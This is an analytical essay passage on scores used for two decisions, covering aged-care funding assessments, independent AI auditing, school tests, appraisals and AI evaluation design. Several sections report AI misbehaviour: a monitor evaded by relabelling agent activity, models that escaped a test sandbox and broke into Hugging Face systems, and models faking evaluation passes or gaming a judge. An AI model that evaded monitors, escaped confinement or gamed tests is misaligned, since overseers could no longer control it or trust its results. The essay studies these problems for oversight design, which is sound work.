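ACFI distorted care as well as scores. Many homes routinely gave residents four twenty-minute sessions of physiotherapy for pain because they attracted high funding. The treatment could harm residents with very thin skin, and light exercise might have been better for them. Homes also had a financial reason to let residents become less mobile.

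The government tried to control the cost by changing the instrument or limiting annual increases in its rates, which rose only about half as fast as wages. Homes could make up the difference by claiming more, and the government accepted that some probably did. A home that scored its residents honestly would have received only the low increases.

Researchers found that ACFI scores explained only 20% of the variation in the cost of residents' care, so even an honest assessor could not have made the instrument work well. Homes could still have gained by choosing residents whose funding exceeded the cost of their care. The reform replaced both the instrument and the assessor, so any improvement since could be due to either.

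### Outside assessors take over

Under the Australian National Aged Care Classification (AN-ACC), homes no longer do the assessments that determine their subsidy, though they still make their own for planning care. An experienced nurse, physiotherapist or occupational therapist from an outside organisation assesses each resident instead, which takes about an hour. Part of the subsidy is now the same for every resident in a home, because the research behind the AN-ACC found that about half of staff time goes on care that residents share, such as supervision at night.

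The Australian Government expected the change to save homes about A$225 million a year. Homes would save A$236 million on claiming and spend about A$11 million on things such as helping assessors and reporting costs. The estimate leaves out what the government pays the outside assessors, so it is not the saving to the country.

Outside assessment can also take longer, since someone has to visit. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Quality assurance of residential aged care funding assessments* gives targets of 90% of assessments within 28 days of referral and 97% within 56 days. The condition of a resident who enters a home after a serious illness can change a great deal in that time.

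To check the assessors, the department sometimes has two of them see the same resident at the same time and score her without conferring. In late 2023 the accounting firm Ernst & Young analysed such pairs and estimated their consistency at about 83.3%, compared with an industry standard of 70%. This is good evidence that assessors use the tool in much the same way, but weaker evidence that they choose the right class, because both see the resident on the same day and can be misled by the same notes.

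### How homes can still influence the class

When the government proposed the AN-ACC, it rated the risk of gaming as low. But assessors still read the home's clinical notes and talk to its staff. They are trained to look into any mismatch between what they hear and what they see, but an hour gives them little chance to judge how a resident behaves at night.

The government also expected ACFI consultants to find other work. By 2026 some consultants were selling advice on the new system. Andrea (2026), in *Aged Care Funding*, a guide from the consultancy HCPA, calls preparing for the assessor's visit "the highest-return activity in AN-ACC optimisation". Andrea warns that a resident who is calm during the visit may seem to need less care than she does, and advises homes to keep thorough records. Such preparation can make an assessment more accurate, but a home could also use it to exaggerate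 a resident's needs. HCPA says that providers typically find ways to raise funding by 15–25%, but this is a sales claim, and the guide gets the order of the classes wrong.

Homes also have some control over when assessors reassess a resident. According to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, a home can ask for a new class if a resident's needs have changed significantly, or for a reconsideration if it disagrees with a decision. Suppose assessors put 5 residents in 100 in a class that is too high and 5 in one that is too low. If the home successfully challenges only the low ones, the 5 remaining errors are all in its favour, and its average class is too high even though the assessors were impartial.

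A home has a financial reason to report a decline in a resident's health, but usually not an improvement. The royal commission that investigated Australian aged care recommended that residents who improve should not have to be reassessed. Skipping the reassessment makes the classes less accurate, but a home that helps a resident walk again keeps her funding, some of which it could have lost under ACFI.

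The department analyses assessments for unusual patterns and can recommend that a resident be reassessed. It could also reassess a random sample of residents whose homes had not asked for a reassessment. This would show how far recorded classes were from current needs, including any upward drift, much as the Gujarat colleges showed how far auditors' readings were from actual pollution.

The government also offered an annual study of homes' costs to guide the price it pays. This should limit the total bill if homes inflate their residents' classes. But a lower price would also reduce the income of homes that had not inflated anything, just as Medicare's uniform cut to risk scores reduces payments to insurers that had not inflated theirs.

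### One class, two decisions

The AN-ACC changed who produces the score but did not end the dual use, and it made a new one possible. ACFI scores set homes' income but not a minimum staffing time. The royal commission wanted a minimum based on the new funding classes, so that homes with needier residents would have to provide more care. A resident's class now affects both the subsidy and the minutes of care the home must provide.

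Independent assessment makes it harder for a home to overstate residents' needs to get more money or understate them to avoid hiring. It works less well when the home has to request the assessment. If a resident stops walking, a home that can't find enough nurses may prefer not to request one, because moving the resident to a higher class would also raise its staffing target. The decline would then go unrecorded.

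Nor does an impartial assessor make a class based on costs a good guide to rosters.

### When few people can do the assessing

Medicaid home care in the United States has a similar conflict. An agency that both decides how much help someone needs and sells that help can increase its income by finding more need. In 2014 a federal rule restricted this dual role in Medicaid's main programmes for people who would otherwise need care in an institution. Anyone who provides a person's services, or works for a company that does, generally can't manage that person's case or write their care plan. A related rule for another Medicaid programme also covers the people who assess needs.

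Both rules allow an exception where the only willing and qualified organisation in an area also provides the services. The state must then add protections, such as separating the two functions within the organisation. In a remote county, a strict ban could leave people with nobody to arrange their care. But the exception applies where residents have the fewest alternatives, and two departments of one agency still share a budget.

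An assessor who is independent of the provider may still depend on the payer. In Australia, the government pays both the subsidy and the organisations that assess residents. If it renewed contracts more readily for organisations that assigned residents to lower classes, assessors would have a reason to understate needs. Dual assessments wouldn't reveal this if both assessors were under the same pressure. Homes' right to ask for reconsideration gives some protection, which is one reason to keep that right even though homes use it selectively.

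### Who should pay an AI auditor?

AI companies mostly choose the outside organisations that test their models, and negotiate the terms in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system for the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would check companies' claims about safety and security using confidential information, including internal records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole organisation, since a test of one model can't show whether its developer protects it from theft or takes warnings seriously.

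The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this for AI.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should not depend on the findings, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor on a fixed fee may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. They suggest that the money could come instead from insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Evidence on these alternatives is limited, so Brundage and colleagues don't choose among them and recommend research, with some progress by the end of 2026.

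Even if someone else paid, an evaluator would still depend on the company for access to its unreleased models and internal systems, and the company could refuse that access next time. Even a charity that charges nothing could lose its most important work by publishing an unwelcome result. AI companies can usually turn away an evaluator, whereas Gujarat's factories had to accept the auditor they were assigned.

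Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members do so if they disclose it.

Accountants have rules against relying too much on one client, typically with a threshold of 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only leading AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%. According to the proposal, a higher threshold may be necessary because there are so few of these developers. An auditor could also take other work, though selling advice to the same companies would create a new conflict of interest.

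Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became standard. This is a reason for someone else to check the auditors, and the proposal recommends a separate body that could inspect their work and withdraw their accreditation. The contributors' interests don't justify dismissing the proposal, which would restrict their own employers.

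### Working inside the company

Eight evaluation organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. For evaluators who work inside a company, the standard's conditions include full control over what they write, no significant commercial ties to the company and no payment that depends on the outcome. These conditions protect the evaluator's conclusions, but a developer can still choose an evaluator it expects to be sympathetic.

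Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first two assessments of this kind. An embedded evaluator usually works in the developer's offices and has access to systems, staff and documents much as an employee does. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored the AI agents it uses internally. Among other problems, METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitoring system missed it. An outsider who could only send questions to a model would have had little chance of finding this.

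The second assessment was more constrained. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

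The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluation to become continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive information from these reports but could not block findings just because they were embarrassing. As long as assessments are occasional and voluntary, a company can invite evaluators only when it expects a good result.

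Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things as the staff do, and the company may also be a future employer. Rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining a company they have assessed would help, as banking supervisors and nuclear inspectors already do. But each new evaluator has to learn complicated systems, and a long waiting period could deter the few qualified people. Charnock et al. suggest having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings instead.

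Deep access also burdens the developer, because evaluators may see valuable trade secrets and staff have to spend time supervising them and answering questions. Company laptops and limits on taking information off-site reduce the risk of leaks, but the company shouldn't be able to use such controls to keep evaluators away from a problem. Charnock and colleagues would require the company to give a specific reason whenever it refused a request.

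### What the law requires

Independent evaluation is becoming a legal duty in some places. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use qualified independent evaluators when they can find them. Signing is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

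Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with its safety requirements. The audit requirement begins in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The safety requirements include publishing a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could find that a company had met its legal obligations without concluding that its models were safe.

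Developers must hire their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. Gujarat also required audits, certified the auditors and threatened to strike off dishonest ones, yet more than a quarter of readings were falsely reported as within the limit. AI developers differ from textile plants in many ways, and a prominent auditor has more of a reputation to lose. Still, Illinois could reduce the risk before 2028 by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fee on developers. It could then have a second auditor repeat a random sample of the checks without warning. Because so few auditors are available, the second might often be a competitor of the first, but it would at least have little reason to overlook mistakes.

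## Using a separate measure for each purpose

An independent assessor can reduce distortion in a score, but the same score may still be used for two decisions that need different information. The other remedy is to use a different measure for each decision. People may still distort the measure they gain from, but the other decision no longer depends on it.

### Why one school test struggles to do two jobs

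American states use school tests both to track what pupils know and to judge their teachers. The economist Derek Neal argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (2013) that one test can't do both well, because the features that make a test good for tracking also make it easy to coach for.

Suppose Chicago's fifth graders score higher in 2012 than in 2011. If the 2012 questions are all new and untried, nobody can tell whether the pupils knew more or the test was easier. Test developers therefore repeat some old questions, or try out new ones on other pupils to learn how hard they are. In many systems, a fifth or more of the questions come from the previous year's test. Developers try to make this shared part a small version of the whole test, which also makes an old test an excellent guide to the next one.

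Test formats also stay predictable, because developers prefer questions that consistently separate stronger pupils from weaker ones in trials and keep writing the kinds that have worked. They also give writers detailed guidelines so that each year's test covers the curriculum in a similar way. This predictability matters little when teachers have nothing to gain from the scores, but a teacher whose job depends on them can drill pupils on old questions and on tricks for familiar formats. Neal calls this coaching, and it raises scores by more than it improves pupils' knowledge.

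His most striking evidence comes from the regulation exam, one of four that Americans must pass to become certified public accountants. Its pass rate rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while its content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011 the accountants' institute changed the format but not the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. It partly recovered in 2012.

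The institute said that its scoring kept the standard constant, so a higher pass rate meant that candidates were better prepared. Neal thinks they were better prepared for the format, because companies sold practice that closely imitated it. The institute had announced the changes more than a year ahead, so some well-prepared candidates may have hurried to take the old version, which could explain part of the drop.

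Coaching does less harm when an exam only has to select people. If the best candidates learn the tricks as easily as everyone else, the exam still ranks all the candidates correctly. But a school system that judges teachers by test scores is trying to improve teaching, and coaching takes lesson time away from it.

### Checking the scores against a second test

A second test that teachers have no reason to prepare for can show whether coaching has inflated scores on the first. Between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky fourth graders' reading scores rose sharply on the state's high-stakes test but slipped slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for teachers. Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher who studied the Kentucky scores, said the two should have moved more or less together and called the state gains "bogus", according to Education Week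 (2008). Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, also compared state tests with NAEP and found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

A second test also helps to rule out a change in the pupils as the reason for higher scores. Chicago put 71 elementary schools on probation in 1996–97, and its test scores rose substantially in the second half of the decade. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* points out that the city's pupils may have changed in those years, for example if middle-class families returned. Such a change should raise scores on both tests, whereas coaching for one test should mainly raise scores on that test.

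These comparisons aren't conclusive, because two tests never cover exactly the same material. Kentucky's teachers may have improved at teaching material that only the state tested. Neal accepts this, but without some score inflation, he finds it hard to explain why scores rose so fast on one test and little or not at all on the other.

The cause is also disputed. *Source of Lake Wobegon* criticises researchers who blame high stakes and coaching for inflated scores while dismissing deliberate cheating by educators. It objects that their evidence depends largely on an experiment in an unnamed school district with unnamed tests. The Kentucky results don't have that weakness, but either coaching or cheating could produce a gap between scores on two tests. Both would mislead anyone using the state scores to track what pupils know.

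### Neal's two tests

Neal proposes keeping an ordinary, predictable test to track pupils' knowledge, with no consequences for teachers. A second test, used only to judge teachers and schools, would have new questions in unpredictable formats every year. Neal's earlier slides, *Two for the Price of One?* (2011), also advise limiting multiple-choice questions, because teachers may spend lessons teaching pupils when to guess.

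Results from the second test wouldn't be comparable from year to year, but Neal says they don't need to be. Officials would group pupils who started the year at a similar level and rank the pupils within each group by their results at the end. A school's rating would be its pupils' average percentile. A rating of 60 would mean that, on average, its pupils did better than 60% of those who started at a similar level. The ranking requires only that everyone in a group take the same test that year.

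The proposal has several drawbacks. Someone has to write and mark unfamiliar questions every year, which is hard to avoid. Some pupils also have to take two tests, though officials could reduce their number by giving the tracking test to only a sample. Without trials beforehand, some questions will be poor, so individual pupils' results will be less reliable. Neal expects much of this error to average out across a school. It would average out less for a teacher with one small class, and teachers who dislike risk may want higher pay to accept the remaining error.

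Ranking also means a school can improve and still get a worse rating if others improve more. This prevents officials from rating everyone above average, but it gives schools less reason to share good ideas with their rivals. Neal presented the two-test system as a subject for research, so the evidence that a single test causes problems is much stronger than the evidence that his alternative would work.

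### Ratings for pay and ratings for improvement

Employers often use one appraisal both to set an employee's pay and to help her improve. *Whither Performance Appraisal* calls these roles "inherently incompatible" because a manager who acts as a judge finds it harder to be a helpful counsellor.

The best-known argument for separating the purposes of appraisal came from a study at General Electric, which Meyer, Kay and French (1981) described in *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal*, first published in 1965. They found that criticism tended to make employees defensive, and that employees improved less in the areas their managers criticised most. They recommended discussing pay and improvement at separate meetings. However, their results concern how employees respond to an appraisal and don't show whether the ratings were accurate. A manager who brings the same rating to both meetings is still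 using one measurement for two purposes.

*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combines 22 studies of performance ratings, with a total sample of 57,775. In each study, researchers varied what raters thought the ratings were for. Ratings for administrative decisions, such as pay and promotion, averaged a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average administrative rating would be higher than about 63% of the others.

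About half of the earlier studies had found no such effect. Jawahar and Williams found a larger difference when practising managers rated real subordinates at work than in artificial settings. This fits the idea that stakes cause the leniency, because a manager who gives a real employee a low rating may cost her a pay rise and then have to keep working with her.

An employer can't correct this by subtracting the same amount from every rating, because managers inflate ratings for people they like and sometimes lower them to punish people who cause trouble. Research that Jawahar and Williams cite gives mixed evidence on how much less informative this makes ratings. Job interviews had an average correlation of 0.47 with later ratings made for research and 0.36 with ratings made for administrative decisions. Tests of mental ability showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.83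 respectively, but the higher figure came from only 10 studies with 581 people. The evidence that pay decisions raise ratings is clearer than the evidence that they make ratings less informative.

Each kind of feedback may also have its own benefits. *Administrative and Developmental Functions in Performance Appraisals* (Stephan and Dorfman, 1989) reports an experiment in which administrative feedback improved people's accuracy but not their speed, while developmental feedback improved their speed but not their accuracy.

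A second measure can lose its accuracy once someone attaches stakes to it. For example, if the Australian government based minimum staffing on the assessments that care homes make to plan care, homes would have a reason to understate residents' needs.

### Rejecting a bad model and training on the test

AI developers use a separate measure when they keep a held-out evaluation, a test that plays no part in training or tuning. They still act on the result, since they may refuse to release a model that fails. But using a test to decide on release can have very different effects from training on it.

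Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are good and 900 are bad in some way that is hard to see. A test passes 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90 good models and 90 bad ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good, up from 10%. Rejecting the models that fail doesn't change any model, so it doesn't train the bad ones to pass.

Training on the test changes the models, and it may teach a bad model to pass without becoming good. In the last row of the table, bad models pass as often as good ones, so the test no longer provides any information about whether a model is good.

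| How the developer uses the test | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Chance that a passing model is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to reject models | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| To reject models, after some feedback has leaked | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| To train models that learn to fake a pass | 90 | 810 | 10% |

The middle row shows what can happen when staff see why earlier models failed and adjust the next ones to avoid those failures. The test results then influence training, even though nobody has trained on the test directly. The figure of 360 is invented, and the real number would depend on how much staff learned and what they did with it. A test can also overlap with training from the start. For example, OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped train the update.

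Repeated selection causes a further problem if the candidates resemble one another. The 50% figure assumes that each candidate has an independent 10% chance of being good, but a developer's candidates usually come from the same team and similar methods. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the whole approach works and every candidate is good, and a 90% chance that every candidate is bad. If the first candidate passes, there is still a 50% chance that it is good. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%. A developer who reports the pass but not the earlier failures leaves out the most important evidence.

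Picking the highest score is also riskier than accepting any model that passes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of raising a score: training a model, choosing among its answers and rewriting its instructions. All three can exploit a judge's mistakes. Choosing among answers can only return an answer the model has already produced, but a larger sample is more likely to include a rare one that the judge overrates. If one answer in 1,000 wrongly gets top marks, the chance of finding at least one is 1% among 10 answers and 63% among 1,000. An equal error on every answer would do no harm here because it wouldn't change the ranking.

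Rewriting a model's instructions can mislead a judge without any change to the model itself. Wahi describes a defect-finding system in which an automatic revision to the instructions made the model imitate the vocabulary that the judge favoured. The judge then approved 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%. The developer needed a separate measure to notice that the reported defects were no more likely to be real.

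### What private benchmarks can and can't do

A developer that never sees the questions in a test may still know what kinds of task the test covers and train only for those. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a mathematical model of a developer and an evaluator. The evaluator wants AI models to be good at everything that matters to society but knows only some of the relevant tasks. The developer wants a high score and may know about tasks that the evaluator doesn't, such as safety problems it found in its own tests.

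If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private list, the developer's best response is to train for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely each one seems. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, so the evaluator may get a better model by revealing less.

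This works only if the developer's guesses roughly match what matters to society. A developer that correctly believes the evaluator tests only mathematics and coding will still train mainly for those. Truong and colleagues note that outsiders can't always measure what developers believe.

A score based on one random task is also very noisy. Using four times as many tasks halves the random error, but it also tells the developer more about what the evaluator tends to test. In the model, if the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, the upper limit on the harm from this leakage is proportional to

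kt / (kt + N)

where k is the number of tasks revealed in each round, t is the number of rounds, and N is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 8 revealed per round, this fraction is 2% after the first round, 17% after ten and 50% after fifty. With 32 per round, it reaches 44% after ten. These figures limit how bad the problem can get, and the actual harm may be much smaller.

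The evaluator can counteract the leakage by finding out what its tests miss, for example from users' reports of failures, and adding tasks that cover it. Truong and colleagues simulated this using data from a real benchmark covering many subjects. Without updates, the developer's training drifted steadily away from what society needed, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With updates, the gap grew at first and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, as many benchmarks do today.

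Updating a collection of benchmarks is slow in practice. HELM, a well-known collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Keeping benchmarks private also makes it harder for outsiders to check an evaluator's work.

Neal's test for judging teachers and these private benchmarks both rely on being hard to predict. But AI evaluators can track progress more easily than schools can. Nobody can give this year's test to last year's fifth graders as they were then, but an evaluator can give it to last year's AI model if the developer still makes that model available. Last year's model and this year's then answer the same new questions, so the evaluator can compare them without repeating old ones.

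A private test can still reward the wrong things. Dave and colleagues compared public and private benchmarks in their simulated AI market. For each of 13 benchmarks, they measured the gap between the published scores and users' satisfaction with the models. When language models made the main decisions, switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. The gap widened on those three in all ten runs.

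This happened because the private versions weighted skills somewhat differently. Suppose a public medical test gives 65% of its marks for knowledge and 35% for reasoning, and a model scores 0.4 on knowledge and 0.6 on reasoning, for a total of 0.47. If the private version weights the two equally, the total rises to 0.50, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. In the simulation, developers had invested heavily in reasoning because most benchmarks rewarded it, so private tests that shifted marks towards reasoning inflated their models' scores. When the private tests kept the public weights, this stable pattern disappeared.

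Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so the 10-to-3 split doesn't predict how real benchmarks would divide. With a different set of opening benchmarks, the clinical and legal tests never widened the gap in runs where fixed rules made the decisions. When the researchers counted only the users who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing the gap and widening it. More generally, an evaluator who makes a test private should check that the private version still measures what the public one was supposed to.

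### Which alignment measures to reserve

An alignment measure tests whether an AI model behaves as its developers intend, for example by checking whether it lies about finishing a task. Researchers disagree about which of these measures developers should train on and which they should reserve for checking the trained model.

Some think developers should reserve any measure that can detect a badly behaved model for rejecting models. Training against the measure may produce a model that hides the behaviour, leaving developers with no way to find out. Even an imperfect measure can make a large difference when it is used only to reject models. In the example, it raised the chance of a good model from 10% to 50%.

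Others reply that this counts the damage to the measure but ignores possible improvements to the model. Training on a good measure early, before a model is clever enough to fake the result, might make it more likely to turn out well. What matters is the combined effect:

odds of a good model after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

In the earlier example, the odds that a model is good are 1 to 9 before the test. Good models pass nine times as often as bad ones, so after a pass the odds are even, a 50% chance. Suppose that training on the measure makes it useless as a test but raises the share of good models from 10% to 60%. The developer is then better off training on it, because 60% is more than 50%. If training raises the share only to 30%, the developer should reserve the measure for testing. Nobody yet has reliable values for these numbers,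 which is largely why the disagreement continues.

Reserving a measure also achieves little when good models are very rare and the measure is weak. If 1% of candidates are good and good candidates are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a candidate that passes has only about a 2% chance of being good. A reserved measure can degrade when developers train on a related one.

Starting again may also be too expensive. In the example, 18% of candidates pass, so a developer would need between five and six training runs on average to get one that does. That may be affordable for a small model but not for the largest ones, and a company that can't afford another run will be tempted to release a model that failed or to train it until it passes. Developers could instead use the reserved measure on small trial runs, drop the training methods that often produce bad models, and save the largest run for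 the best method. But they would also learn something from each trial about how to pass, so they would need to check the final model with a measure they hadn't used in the trials.
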